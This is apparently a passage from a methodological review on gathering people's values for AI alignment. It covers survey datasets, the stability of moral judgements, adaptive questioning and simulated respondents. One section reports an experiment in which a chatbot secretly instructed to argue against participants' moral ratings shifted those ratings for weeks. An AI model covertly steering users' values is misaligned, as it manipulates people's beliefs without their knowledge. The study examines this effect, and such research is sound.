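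| Psych-201 | 208,021 | More varied | Choices in experiments, some questionnaires | 2026 | – |
| SocSci210 | 400,491 | United States | Answers in survey experiments | 2025 | – |
| Talk2AI | 770 | Italian speakers | Surveys and conversations | 2026 | Public |
| PLURAL | 2,000 | 20 | Advice generated from survey answers | 2026 | Public |
| Chiron's data | 288,307 records, some invented | Various | Mixed | 2026 | Public |

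The dates outside the top row are years of publication, and the answers themselves can be much older.

### How PLURAL turns answers into advice

Engineers often train chatbots on examples that each contain a request, a reply the user would prefer and a reply the user would like less. A ticked survey box doesn't have this form, so Agarwal and colleagues used language models to write such examples from the joint survey's answers.

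The researchers first regrouped questions that interviewers had asked together, such as those on the qualities children should learn. This gave 59 groups, which they sorted into three types of belief taken from Milton Rokeach. Prescriptive beliefs concern how people should behave or what is worth pursuing, such as whether children should be obedient. Descriptive beliefs concern what the world is like, such as whether elections are fair. Primitive beliefs are basic convictions that people hold regardless of the evidence, such as belief in God. The researchers also included personal practices, such as attending religious services, in this third type.

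Two researchers sorted the groups independently and agreed on 47 of the 59. Some of this agreement would have happened by chance, so they also calculated Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The raters' kappa was 0.65, which implies that they would have agreed about 42 per cent of the time by chance. They kept the 35 groups that at least one of them had called prescriptive, then reconsidered the rest and added six, leaving 41 groups and removing 18.

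Leaving out descriptive beliefs makes sense if the aim is to learn what people think an adviser should recommend. But those beliefs can explain why people favor a recommendation. One person may want a strong leader because she admires authority, and another because he thinks the elections are rigged. A chatbot that had only their prescriptive answers would treat them alike.

The researchers then chose 100 people in each of 20 countries to match the national mix of sex, age and education. They found in simulations that a sample of 100 can match this mix closely. A sample that small still gives only a rough measure of opinion. On a question that splits a country evenly, the usual margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way.

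For each person and each group of questions, a language model received the person's background, the questions and the person's answers. It wrote five situations in which this person might ask an AI for advice, each with a preferred and a less preferred reply. Language models then made each reply longer and more persuasive. Five situations for each of 41 groups and 2,000 people should give 410,000 examples, but Agarwal and colleagues report roughly 500,000.

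### What people never said

In one example, a factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike after two accidents in a month. The preferred reply advises against it because the worker could lose their job, and suggests going to the personnel department or a safety agency. In the underlying survey, people only reported whether they had joined such a strike, might join one or would never join one. The respondent presumably answered "never", but said nothing about accidents or safety agencies, and might have given that answer only because they were retired.

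The conversion also removes respondents' doubt. Agarwal and colleagues told the models to "take sides" and argue strongly for the selected answer, and did not tell them to argue less strongly for people who only mildly agreed.

They checked 50 examples by hand and judged 49 faithful to the respondent's answers. With so few examples, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the faithful share runs from about 90 to nearly 100 per cent. Some background details were wrong, such as a cannabis shop in Japan, where marijuana is illegal. In another test, a computer guessed which of five countries a person came from. It was right 89 per cent of the time using the original answers and 78 per cent using the generated advice, compared with 20 per cent by chance. The advice therefore preserves much of the difference between countries, though national stereotypes in the models' output could also make countries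 easy to tell apart.

Less of SocSci210 is invented, because the recorded responses are the participants' own. A language model rearranged each study's files into a description of the person, the material they saw and their response. The main risk is that the model misread the files. If it reversed one answer scale in a study of average size, it would reverse the recorded answers of 1,907 people.

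Ye and colleagues had to invent more because individual answers to many experiments aren't public. They created respondents whose answers matched the published averages, spreads and treatment effects, but many different populations can fit the same figures. For example, answers on a scale from 1 to 7 have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2 if half the people answer 2 and half answer 6, or if the answers are spread evenly over all seven points. Only the first population has two opposing camps, so such records are unsuitable for studying how divided people are.

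### Why values and conduct are rarely on the same record

*BehaviorBench* (2026), a test for models that predict behaviour, uses the choices of 6,279 people in economic games and about a million responses to a public personality test. The two sets come from different sources, so researchers can't use them to find out whether people who describe themselves as kind share more money.

Questionnaire answers and records of behavior are usually collected separately, because psychologists run the questionnaires while shops, charities and auction sites record behavior for their own purposes. Election offices deliberately make it impossible to connect a ballot to a voter. Ye and colleagues add that privacy and institutional rules make most detailed records of individuals inaccessible.

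In *Databases of human behaviour and preferences?*, Stuart Armstrong (2020) asked for data on real people's decisions, and other forum users suggested eBay auctions, online poker, dating sites and Minecraft. These could supply plenty of decisions, but researchers would need a separate survey to learn what the bidders or players thought they valued.

Suppose the council wants to link its survey to the river trust's donations. The council would need residents' permission for this use, and the trust would need its donors' permission. An independent office could then receive names from both, match them and replace each name with a random code. Analysts would see Ruth's answer next to her donations but not her name.

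Errors in matching would bias the result. If Ruth donated under her maiden name, the office might miss the donation, and she would wrongly appear to have broken her promise. People who refuse permission may also differ from those who give it, perhaps because they promised money and never paid.

Researchers can avoid the matching problem by collecting both kinds of evidence themselves. Psych-201 contains both choices and questionnaire answers for some participants. But participants who know that the same researcher will see their answers and their actions may try to make the two agree. Collecting the two several weeks apart would help, provided people's answers don't change in the meantime.

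### The same question a week later

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people about the same six dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart, to test how much their answers changed. In each dilemma, an agent could sacrifice one person to save five, and participants marked on a seven-point scale whether the agent should do so.

The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.66, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.58 to 0.72. People changed 49 per cent of their ratings, by about two points on average. They switched between "should" and "should not" in 14 per cent of cases. The rate was 10 per cent for the footbridge dilemma (interval 7 to 14) and 20 per cent for the least stable dilemma (16 to 26).

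Answers to dilemmas about killing are about as stable as answers to moral questionnaires. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite two studies of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which found correlations from 0.46 to 0.82 between repeated answers about general principles. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) compared dilemmas with two moral questionnaires and found similar stability.

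Most of the instability in people's answers looks like noise rather than the result of further thought. *How stable are moral judgments* (2022) reports that when researchers asked people a third time, their earlier changes tended not to last. People who scored higher for reflective or open-minded thinking were also no more or less likely to change their answers.

A simple model shows what this means for a stored answer. Suppose each person leans one way but gives the opposite answer with probability e each time. They switch sides between two sessions if exactly one answer is wrong, so

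2e(1 − e) = 0.14, which gives e ≈ 0.08.

About one stored answer in 13 would then be the opposite of that person's real view. Asking three times and taking the majority answer would reduce this to less than one in 50. The errors probably aren't spread so evenly, though, because people with no settled view switch often and others hardly ever do. Repetition would help less with the people who switch often, since they have no clear lean to uncover.

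Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) repeated their questions more often in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*. Participants chose which of two patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The researchers changed the order of the patients and their features so that people wouldn't notice the repeated pairs. Thirty people took part in the first study and 82 in the second.

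In the second study, when nearly everyone agreed on a pair of patients, each person chose the same patient about 99 per cent of the time. On three controversial pairs, people made their usual choice only 86 to 88 per cent of the time. For the least stable pair, the 95 per cent interval was roughly 83 to 89 per cent, assuming all 82 people were included. Someone who decided 20 times by tossing a coin would still make their "usual" choice about 59 per cent of the time, so 86 per cent indicates less consistency than it seems to.

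Stored answers are therefore least reliable on the questions that divide people, which are the ones a council most needs to ask. Boerstler and colleagues also found that people were less consistent on pairs that took them longer or they found difficult. Response time and a difficulty rating would be easy to add to Ruth's record, and both would help later users decide which questions to ask again.

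### From one survey wave to the next

Over years, real changes in values matter more than noise. The World Values Survey has asked some of the same questions since the 1980s, but it usually surveys different people each time. *Beyond Static Snapshots* (Pi, Miao and colleagues, 2026) therefore follows groups, such as young women with higher education and a medium income, across three waves in China (2007, 2012 and 2018) and three in the United States (2006, 2011 and 2017). American groups changed more than Chinese ones, and in both countries younger groups were more sensitive to outside events.

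The comparison is rough because Pi and colleagues reduced each group's answers to the most common one. On a yes-or-no question, a fall in support from 51 to 49 per cent counts as a change, but a fall from 90 to 55 per cent does not. Groups that began evenly divided will therefore seem more changeable.

A group's values can also change even if nobody in it changes their mind. The youngest group covers ages 18 to 44. In the 11 years between the first and last American waves, everyone who was over 33 at the first wave left the group, and people aged 18 to 28 at the last wave joined it. If all ages are equally common, these newcomers make up about 40 per cent of the group. Suppose 30 per cent of the original members and 55 per cent of the newcomers support some policy, and nobody changes their answer. Support in the group then rises from 30 to 40 per cent.

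How the council can use old records depends on why the town's answers changed. If new people arrived, Ruth's answer from eleven years ago may still be right for her but no longer match the town's average. If people changed their minds, her answer may be out of date too. Researchers have to ask the same people again to find out which happened.

### Five minutes with a chatbot

Conversations can change answers much faster. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recruited 54 people at the University of Hong Kong and excluded one whose data were incomplete. Each participant read eight short scenes, such as a teacher hitting a sleepy pupil's hand with a ruler, and rated how immoral the behaviour in each was from 1 to 9. After each rating they talked to a chatbot for five minutes, then rated the scene again.

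For four of the scenes, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. For the other four, it chatted about neutral subjects such as cats and dogs. Two weeks later, 47 people rated all the scenes again.

| What the chatbot did | People | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for leniency | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
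| Argued for strictness | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Talked about something else | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Teng and colleagues report large effects, measured as Cohen's d (the change in standard deviations): 0.83 to 1.05 for leniency, and 1.58 for strictness right after the talk, rising to 2.27 at follow-up (2.07 in their summary). Dividing the changes by the average spread of the ratings before and after instead gives smaller but still considerable effects of about 0.6 and 0.7 for leniency and 0.95 at both times for strictness. The claim that the effects grew over two weeks is weak, because the later ratings did not differ significantly from those right after the talk.

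The researchers give no confidence intervals, but rough ones can be calculated from their test statistics. Right after the talk, ratings had moved in the chatbot's direction by 11 per cent of their starting value relative to the control scenes, with an interval of about 5 to 17 per cent. Two weeks later the shift was 13 per cent, with an interval from just above 0 to 25 per cent, so the lasting effect could be large or almost nothing.

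Another reason to doubt the lasting effect is that high ratings tend to fall and low ones tend to rise when people answer again, because some of the first ratings were unusually extreme. The chatbot always pushed in the same direction as this drift. When Teng and colleagues split the control scenes by their first rating, the high ones hadn't moved right after the neutral chat, but two weeks later they had fallen too. So the immediate effect seems real, but part of the later one would probably have happened without the chatbot. The neutral chat also gave people no extra time to think about the scene, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the chatbot's arguments from that of five minutes' thought.

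Ratings of how much punishment the person in the scene deserved hardly shifted in the chatbot's direction, so a shift in one recorded judgement may not extend to related ones. Researchers who use a chatbot as an interviewer, as in Moral Graph Elicitation, should at least store the whole conversation, because it may have changed the answer it was meant to record.

### Consent, privacy and access

Teng and colleagues promised their participants that they would use the data only for research and in anonymised form. It is unclear whether this promise covers a company that studies the data to build a product. The people whose answers went into PLURAL spoke to interviewers between 2017 and 2022, when few of them could have expected a language model to write advice on their behalf. If one of them said that bribery can be justified, the dataset contains arguments for bribery. Agarwal and colleagues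 deliberately kept such views to avoid imposing their own values, and they leave it to others to decide how to handle them.

Removing names doesn't make a record anonymous. Suppose Ruth's town has 20,000 adults whose ages span 60 years. They have about 22,000 possible dates of birth, or 44,000 combinations of birth date and sex. If these are equally common, there is about a 63 per cent chance that no other adult in town shares Ruth's combination. If the council stores her year of birth instead of the full date, she shares her combination with about 166 people.

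The public file of *Talk2AI* lists each participant's date of birth, gender, household size, education and employment, and whether they were in financial distress. Among 770 people, a date of birth and gender will nearly always identify one person. Someone who knew a friend's date of birth and knew she had taken part could probably find out whether she had money problems.

Opinions can identify people too. Fifteen yes-or-no questions allow 32,768 patterns of answers, more than there are adults in Ruth's town. Many people will share the common patterns, but a neighbour who knows a few of Ruth's more unusual views might recognise her. Her written reason makes this easier. Deleting all the reasons and detailed answers would be a poor solution, because they also make a record useful for new questions. The council could instead publish age bands and broad results, and let approved researchers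 work with the full records on its own computers.

Access currently depends mostly on whoever collected the data. The World Values Survey offers its data for free, according to the Center for Political Studies, and the licence for Psych-101 allows commercial use. Teng and colleagues decide on each request for their data. The people who gave the answers usually have no further say in who can use them.

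Ruth may be happy for the council to consult her answer about the lake, but not for an advertiser to use it. A general question about "research" doesn't let her make that distinction, so the form should list the likely uses separately and offer to contact her about others. It should also tell her that if she withdraws, the council can delete its own copy of her record, but can't recall copies that others have downloaded or easily remove the record's influence from a model already trained on it.

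## How can earlier answers reduce what later participants are asked?

The council now has 1,000 records on file, including Ruth's, and has to decide what to do about the lake. It could use the records to ask fewer people, or to ask each person fewer questions. If it wants the town's average, it can leave out most residents and give the rest a short form. If it wants an accurate record of Ruth, it has to predict the answers she hasn't given, and a method that estimates the average well may still predict her answers badly.

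Researchers can also use earlier answers to choose both whom to ask and what to ask. According to *Whom to Query for What* (2026), most adaptive methods choose only the questions and take the respondents as given, although completed responses are often the scarcest resource. In its example, election pollsters choose which voters to contact next and what to ask them, so that a few answers reveal as much as possible about everyone else.

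### Giving each person part of the questionnaire

The simplest method, multiple matrix sampling, doesn't need earlier data. It gives each respondent only some of the questions. *Power analysis for a linear regression model when regressors are matrix sampled* (2017) explains the name by describing a table with a row for each person and a column for each question, where matrix sampling fills selected cells instead of the whole rows that an ordinary survey fills.

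If the council divides 30 questions into three blocks of ten and each resident answers two blocks, everyone skips a third of the questions. With 1,000 residents, each question still gets about 667 answers, and the margin of error on an evenly split question rises only from 3.1 to 3.8 percentage points.

The council could go further and give each resident only one block, but then nobody would answer questions from different blocks. If half the town supports cleaning the river and half supports cleaning the lake, the council couldn't tell whether the same people support both. *Statistical Matching using Fractional Imputation* (2015) explains that some designs therefore give every pair of questions to at least some respondents. If each resident gets two blocks, about 333 residents answer any given pair of questions from different blocks, which is enough for a rough estimate of the overlap.

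When some participants answer one question and the rest answer another, statisticians can fill in the missing answers using background questions that everyone answered. But they have to assume how the two answers are related among people with the same background, because no one gave both.

American statisticians have studied split questionnaires for a national survey of household spending. *Active Matrix Factorization for Surveys* (2019) describes a version that adaptively assigned people to shorter forms to keep average spending estimates for different categories as precise as possible.

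### Estimating small groups with the help of large ones

Asking fewer people makes results for small places less precise. If the regional government surveys 1,000 people about its forest and the region has 40 districts, each district has about 25 respondents. If 15 of the 25 in the hill district favour the forest, estimated support there is 60 per cent, with a margin of error of 19 points either way.

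Multilevel regression with poststratification, or MRP, makes better use of such a sample. Researchers first fit a model to all 1,000 respondents to estimate how support varies with characteristics such as age and education, with an adjustment for each district. They then weight these estimates by the number of people of each kind who live in the district, according to the census. *Synthetic Area Weighting for Measuring Public Opinion in Small Areas* (2021) explains that the census step corrects for an unrepresentative sample, while the model reduces the random error from having so few respondents in each place.

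In a simplified version that uses only age, suppose 65 per cent of people under 40 and 35 per cent of older people across the region favour the forest. According to the census, 20 per cent of the adults in the hill district are under 40, so the prediction is

0.2 × 65 + 0.8 × 35 = 41 per cent.

Among the 25 local respondents, who happen to have the same mix of ages, the figure was 60 per cent. The model averages this with the census prediction of 41 per cent, giving more weight to the more reliable number. The local result has a variance of about 96 (in squared percentage points). If districts typically differ from their census predictions by 5 points, a variance of 25, the local result gets a weight of 25/(25 + 96), or 0.21. The estimate is then 41 + 0.21 × 19 = 45 per cent, with a margin of about 9 points. Without the model, the government would need about 120 respondents in the district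 to get the same margin.

The saving depends on the assumption that people with the same recorded characteristics would answer alike wherever they live, which *Synthetic Area Weighting* calls "area ignorability". The assumption would fail if the forest were going to cover the hill district's grazing land. If only 20 per cent of the district wanted the forest, the calculation would give about 35 per cent on average, and the government would underestimate the opposition in the district where the trees would go. Like ordinary weighting, the method also assumes that people who respond hold the same views as similar people who don't.

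### Filling gaps from people with similar answers

Age and education predict Ruth's opinions only roughly, and her earlier answers may predict them better. If she skipped the question about the lake, the council could find residents who answered the other questions as she did and use their average answer to estimate hers.

Most researchers now do something slightly more general, called matrix factorisation. *Simple Surveys* (2019) describes it as placing people and questions in one shared space, where each has a few coordinates. A person's predicted answer to a question is the sum of the products of their coordinates. With two dimensions,

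answer ≈ u₁v₁ + u₂v₂,

where u₁ and u₂ belong to the person and v₁ and v₂ to the question. A computer searches for the coordinates that best reproduce the recorded answers, then uses them for the empty cells. If Ruth is at (1.5, −0.5) and the lake question is at (0.8, 0.4), her predicted answer is 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.0. On a scale from −2 to 2, this means that she probably supports cleaning the lake, though not passionately.

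A few coordinates can be enough only if people's answers follow common patterns. *Active Matrix Factorization for Surveys* argues that they usually do, because answers to survey questions are often correlated. *Simple Surveys* adds that factorisation does far better than the usual social science methods when most of the table is empty, but its source for this is an undated manuscript.

The prediction can be wrong. The café owner ticked the same boxes as Ruth, so the computer would give him much the same coordinates and predict that he also wants the lake cleaned. But his café isn't at the lake, and he may not care about the lake. The computer can't distinguish the two until the council asks a question they would answer differently, such as whether to close the riverside footpath to protect the fish.

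The council should also mark every filled-in answer as a prediction. A single best guess looks as certain as a real answer, so anyone who analyses the completed table will overestimate how much the council knows. A common remedy is multiple imputation, in which researchers fill each gap several times with different plausible answers and check how much the results vary. Answers that language models give in people's place should be labelled at least as clearly.

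### What a prior saves, and who pays for it

The council can use any of these predictions as a prior, which is what it expects of a person, based on earlier data, before it asks her anything. A prior can halve the number of questions, but it makes some people's records less accurate.

Suppose the council wants to measure, on a ten-point scale, how strongly each resident cares about lower hospital charges. It has a stock of similar questions, and each answer equals the resident's real position plus random noise with a variance of 2. The average of n answers then has a variance of 2/n, so the council needs 2/0.25 = 8 questions to reach a variance of 0.25.

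Now suppose that earlier surveys allow the council to predict each resident's position from their age and sex, and that real positions vary around the prediction with a variance of 0.5. To combine the prediction with new answers, statisticians add up their precisions, where precision is 1 divided by the variance. The council wants a precision of 1/0.25 = 4. The prior supplies 1/0.5 = 2 and each answer supplies 1/2, so

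2 + n/2 = 4, which gives n = 4.

Four questions do the work of eight. But the resident's own answers supply only half of the precision, so they get only half of the weight:

estimate = ½ × predicted position + ½ × average of own answers.

Ruth has a chronic illness and a lot of hospital bills. If the council predicts a position of 5 for women her age and her real position is 7, her answers will average about 7, but the council's estimate of her position will on average be 6, one point too close to the mean.

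A resident whose real position is exactly 5 has no such problem. For him, half the weight goes to a prediction that happens to be right, so the prior makes his record more accurate. The expected squared error combines the pull towards the mean with the remaining noise:

| Distance from the predicted position | Average pull towards the mean | Squared error, 4 questions and prior | Squared error, 8 questions without prior |
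|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.13 | 0.25 |

The expected squared error of 0.25 is therefore an average over the population. If positions follow a bell curve, four questions give a more accurate record than eight would have for the 68 per cent of residents within 0.7 points of their prediction, and a less accurate one for everyone else. Ruth's expected squared error is four and a half times the average.

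Under that bell curve, only about one resident in 200 would be as far from their prediction as Ruth is. But age and sex are poor predictors of illness, so a whole group of chronically ill residents may be about 2 points from their predictions in the same direction. Averaging their estimates wouldn't help, because the errors don't cancel, and the council would conclude that ill people care less about hospital charges than they do. The estimates would also have only half the variance of the real positions, making the town look more united than it is. If the records are old and the whole town has moved by a point since, the new survey would show only half of the change.

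A check question can reveal some of this. The council asks a fifth question and leaves the answer out of the estimate. If the prior suits a group, the group's check answers will be above and below the estimates about equally often. The check answers of chronically ill residents would average a point above their estimates. A single resident's check answer is too noisy to show this, since it typically misses the estimate by about 1.5 points anyway. But the average miss for 36 residents has a standard error of about 0.24, so a gap of 1 point would be obvious. The council could then make a separate prediction for chronically ill people, provided it had recorded who is ill and thought to look at their answers separately.

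Group averages won't reveal an isolated person with unusual views. To find such people, the council can compare each resident's four answers with the prediction, and ask four more questions if the answers differ from it by more than 1.5 points on average. If the prior is right, 13 per cent of residents will get extra questions, so the average number of questions per resident rises only from 4 to 4.5. The rule would catch about three quarters of those whose views are 2 points away from the prediction. The council could then ignore the prior for the people it catches, or at least give it less weight.

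### Choosing each question for what it should reveal

Some questions are more useful than others, so a computer can also choose the next one based on the answers so far. If those answers suggest that 95 per cent of people like Ruth would say yes to something, asking her will rarely add much information. Her answer is harder to predict when yes and no are equally likely, but the question must also be relevant to the lake. Her choice between tea and coffee may be just as hard to predict, but it has nothing to do with the lake.

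The computer therefore estimates how much the answer to each question would reduce the uncertainty in its predictions. Suppose it gives Ruth an even chance of supporting the lake project, which is an uncertainty of 1 bit. If she said wildlife matters to her, the chance would rise to 80 per cent, and if she said it doesn't, the chance would fall to 20. Either answer would leave 0.72 bits of uncertainty, so the question would remove 0.28 bits. A question about hospital charges that moved the chance only to 55 or 45 per cent would remove less than 0.01 bits. The computer asks about wildlife, updates its estimates, and repeats the calculation until no remaining question would remove much uncertainty.

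*VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) tested a method of this kind on American and British respondents to the World Values Survey. Its model summarises a person's values in 32 numbers, which it learned to infer from the answers of 3,956 people. For each of 848 new people, the model could choose among 131 questions before predicting eight answers it hadn't seen. The researchers repeated the test on PrimeX, a survey of 858 Americans about medicine, science, risk and their general view of the world.

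The measure of success was the "gain", which is how much more accurate the predictions become if the computer has all of a person's available answers. The baseline was a standard adaptive test of the kind common in examinations, which places everyone on a single scale.

| Data and method | Questions asked | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey, Xu and colleagues | 8.1 of 131 | 94% |
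| World Values Survey, standard adaptive test | 6.7 of 131 | 31% |
| PrimeX, Xu and colleagues | about 8 of 33 | 63% |
| PrimeX, standard adaptive test | about 10 of 33 | 58% |

The standard test reached 42 per cent on the World Values Survey with its best stopping rule, though an appendix puts the figure at 35 per cent at most. One scale is enough to measure arithmetic ability, but people's values vary in more than one way. On PrimeX, the difference between the methods was too small to be meaningful.

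Eight questions kept 94 per cent of the gain in accuracy from asking all 131, but that gain was small. The method's lead over the best version of the standard test was 51 per cent of the gain but only 1.65 percentage points of accuracy, so all 131 answers together must have improved the predictions by only about 3 points. In a related test with about 130 answers per person, the model predicted 78.9 per cent of the remaining answers correctly, compared with 72.7 per cent for a prediction that ignored the individual. On questions that divided people more evenly, the figures were 71.1 and 58.7 per cent. Eight questions were nearly as good as the whole questionnaire partly because the whole questionnaire did little to help predict an individual's answers. If the council used such a model to complete Ruth's record, about one predicted answer in five would be wrong.

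The participants in these tests had filled in the full survey years before, and the computer revealed their recorded answers one at a time, so nobody answered a shorter questionnaire. Real respondents might answer eight questions more carefully than 131, because people pay less attention as a survey goes on. But an adaptive survey gives each person a different series of questions, and earlier questions can change later answers. Xu and colleagues also reduced every scale to two sides, so their model predicts which side Ruth takes but not how strongly she holds that view.

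The pull towards the mean appears here too, because PrimeX deliberately moved each person's profile towards the average, by whatever amount predicted best in a separate group. Even so, steering a language model's predictions with these profiles reduced accuracy by 3.7 points on answers where the respondent agreed with the majority, although it raised accuracy overall. PrimeX suggests asking more questions of people whose answers fit the learned pattern poorly, much like the rule for Ruth's four answers, but doesn't test this.

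### When preferences shift during the questions

Adaptive methods can also choose the pairs in a choice experiment. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) doubt that this works as well for moral questions as for shopping, because people's moral choices may change as they think about unfamiliar cases, and nobody knows exactly how people combine moral considerations.

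The researchers tested this doubt on simulated people, who each compared between 5 and 50 pairs of cases, such as two patients who need a kidney. Each simulated person chose by adding up weighted features, and a computer tried to learn the weights from the choices. While the weights stayed fixed, adaptive methods, which choose each new pair based on earlier answers, gave more accurate results than random pairs. The researchers then changed the weights partway through. With five features, the better of two adaptive methods usually overtook random pairs within another 10 or 20 comparisons. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 comparisons, both adaptive methods did no better than random pairs, and sometimes worse, because they relied on earlier answers that no longer applied.

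Adaptive questions also lost most of their advantage when they were based on a wrong model of how people decide, for example when simulated people followed if-then rules instead of adding up weights, or used information that the questions didn't mention. The better adaptive method still beat random questions after as few as 20 pairs when people had fixed weights but sometimes made mistakes between close options. It usually didn't when the weights varied from one question to the next.

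No real people took part, so these results show what could go wrong but not how often it does. Keswani and colleagues call for studies in which people answer both adaptive and random questions. They also mention a simpler use of earlier data, giving everyone a fixed set of the questions that proved most informative about previous participants. A council could try this first. Because everyone would answer the same questions in the same order, later users could compare the answers without adjusting for different paths through the survey.

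If each person followed one moral theory, a computer could identify the theory and deduce her answers instead of asking most of the questions. Seakgwa (2024), in *Developing a Tool for Eliciting Users’ Moral Theories for Automated Moral Agents*, built three tools for finding a user's preferred theory, using questionnaires from cognitive science, scenarios about values, and thought experiments respectively. The tools were about equally easy to use and equally inaccurate, and the theory they assigned to a person did not predict her moral judgements. With only 20 participants, the study could have missed a moderate link. But the students who faced the caged mice give another reason for caution, because the general outlook they expressed on paper was a poor guide to what they did.

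### Interviews by a language model

People may reveal more by explaining an answer than by ticking several boxes. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024) had 21 people teach a computer what they meant by "respectful". Participants watched a simulated farmer move around a small grid of four orchards, only one of which belonged to the farmer. A chatbot asked whether the farmer had acted respectfully and why. It then guessed which features of the behaviour mattered to the participant and suggested others, such as whether the farmer picked up litter. Finally, it asked about a case it was unsure of. A language model used the whole conversation to judge new cases.

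With four examples per person, the system reached a balanced accuracy of 68 per cent, compared with 50 for guessing. Without the discussion of features, it reached 59 per cent. Conventional models trained separately on 30 of each person's judgements also reached 59 per cent.

The interview used four examples instead of 30 but took about twice as much of people's time. The conversation lasted 16 minutes on average, while judging 30 cases would have taken about eight, since participants judged 50 in under 14 minutes. When nine other people discussed dilemmas from the Moral Machine, the conversations took over 18 minutes and the system's accuracy was 65 per cent. Models trained on 30 choices, which took about seven minutes to make, reached 79 per cent.

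The study also shows when other people's answers don help. Blair and colleagues pooled all 630 judgements about respect to train one model, which did no better than guessing. Participants mentioned 12 features, and only one pair of participants used the same set. One person cared only whether the farmer stayed in its own orchard, while three others used seven features each. People agreed more on the Moral Machine dilemmas, where the pooled model reached 77 per cent accuracy. A prior built from the group would therefore have reduced the number of questions needed about those dilemmas, but produced poor predictions about respect.

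This result is weak evidence that people's ideas of respect have nothing in common, because even the individual models were only slightly better than guessing. Many participants did care whether the farmer stayed at home. The result is still a good reason to test a prior on each new topic before using it to shorten the questions. Several participants also said that the chatbot's suggestions had changed what they meant by respect, so the interview partly produced the definition it recorded.

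### Asking again only where choices and reasons conflict

The council could also keep its first form short and follow up only with people whose choices don't fit the reasons they give, like the supporter of the solar subsidy who wrote only about saving money. One more question might clarify what such a person values.

Liscio and colleagues tried this idea on the energy consultation in Súdwest-Fryslân. For each participant, a computer ranked five values twice, once from the points and once from the written reasons. A conflict could mean that the computer had misread the text or that the person was inconsistent. The researchers assumed that the largest conflicts would be the most informative, so in each round they selected the 39 people whose two rankings differed most. They then trained the computer on the correct reading of those people's reasons so that it could interpret everyone else's.

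Choosing people by their conflicts made no clear difference. The computer improved about as fast when the researchers picked people at random, and with either method it came close to its best performance after learning from about 30 per cent of the texts, so most of the reading was unnecessary. One reason the targeting didn't help is that it tended to pick people who had written very little. Their reasons mentioned few values, which left most of the values tied. A ranking full of ties differs a good deal from almost any other, so writing little was counted as a conflict. A better rule would count a conflict only when someone had written a reason that pointed the other way.

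It is also hard to tell when a conflict has been resolved correctly. Rankings that combined points with reasons matched human judges 2.64 times as often as rankings from points alone, but this counts only the comparisons on which the two judges agreed, which were 122 of the 269 that both had made. The participants could settle the matter, but nobody went back to them. The "correct" readings came from labels that annotators had given the texts earlier. No one has yet tested whether people would clear up their own contradictions if asked, or would just pick whichever answer sounded better.

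## Can simulated respondents stand in for people?

The council could have a language model answer every question about the lake in residents' place, instead of just asking residents fewer questions. A model that predicts how a particular person or group would answer is called a simulated respondent.

Whether a town council can survey simulated residents instead of real ones depends on what it wants to know. A model can be right about the town's average opinion but wrong about individuals, or about how widely their opinions differ. It could also be wrong about the result of an experiment, such as how much support for a proposal would rise if residents first read a leaflet about it.

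### What the model has to go on

In the simplest method, researchers give a language model a few demographic details about a person, such as a 52-year-old woman from a small town, and tell it to answer as she would. Lisa Argyle and colleagues tried this in *Out of One, Many* (2023). They gave GPT-3, an early language model, short descriptions of real participants in American election surveys, and its answers about voting closely followed the participants' own. James Bisbee and colleagues were more sceptical in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024). Their simulated Americans' answers were close to the real averages but varied too little, and the same instructions gave different results a few months later.

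Researchers now often give the model much more, such as a person's answers to earlier surveys or the transcript of a long interview. A simulation of one real person is called a digital twin. Researchers can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further, on many people's records and answers.

Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) describes an elaborate version, in which each simulated respondent was the "twin" of a real person. The twin was given the person's demographic details, their 71 answers from a 2025 survey, and comments about them from a second model playing a social scientist. It then took a new survey one question at a time, in the same language and order as the person, with its previous answers added to the instructions to keep it consistent.

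### A thousand long interviews

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, tested how much an interview adds. The current version of the study, revised since it was first posted, uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. The researchers paid 1,052 American adults $60 each to talk to an AI voice interviewer for about two hours, fill in surveys, take part in five experiments and play economic games for real money. The interviewer asked for each person's life story and views on society, and made up its own follow-up questions. Two weeks later, the participants repeated everything except the interview.

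The main test used 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey on subjects such as politics, religion and family. The researchers withheld each answer they were predicting, and dropped 27 questions that resembled something in the interview.

| What the prediction used | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographic labels | 60.4% |
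| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same, with a different model after fine-tuning | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Demographic labels were hardly better than giving everyone the most common answer. The interview added nine points, and so did the other survey answers.

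Researchers often divide a simulation's accuracy by how consistently people repeat their own answers. Here, that gives 72.8/79.5, or 92 per cent, but giving everyone the most common answer scores 75 per cent by the same measure. A model could also predict people's answers more accurately than they repeat them. When someone answers twice, both answers contain noise, whereas a model that always predicted her settled view would be compared with only one noisy answer. If all the questions were yes-or-no and everyone departed from their settled views equally often, such a model would be right about 88 per cent of the time.

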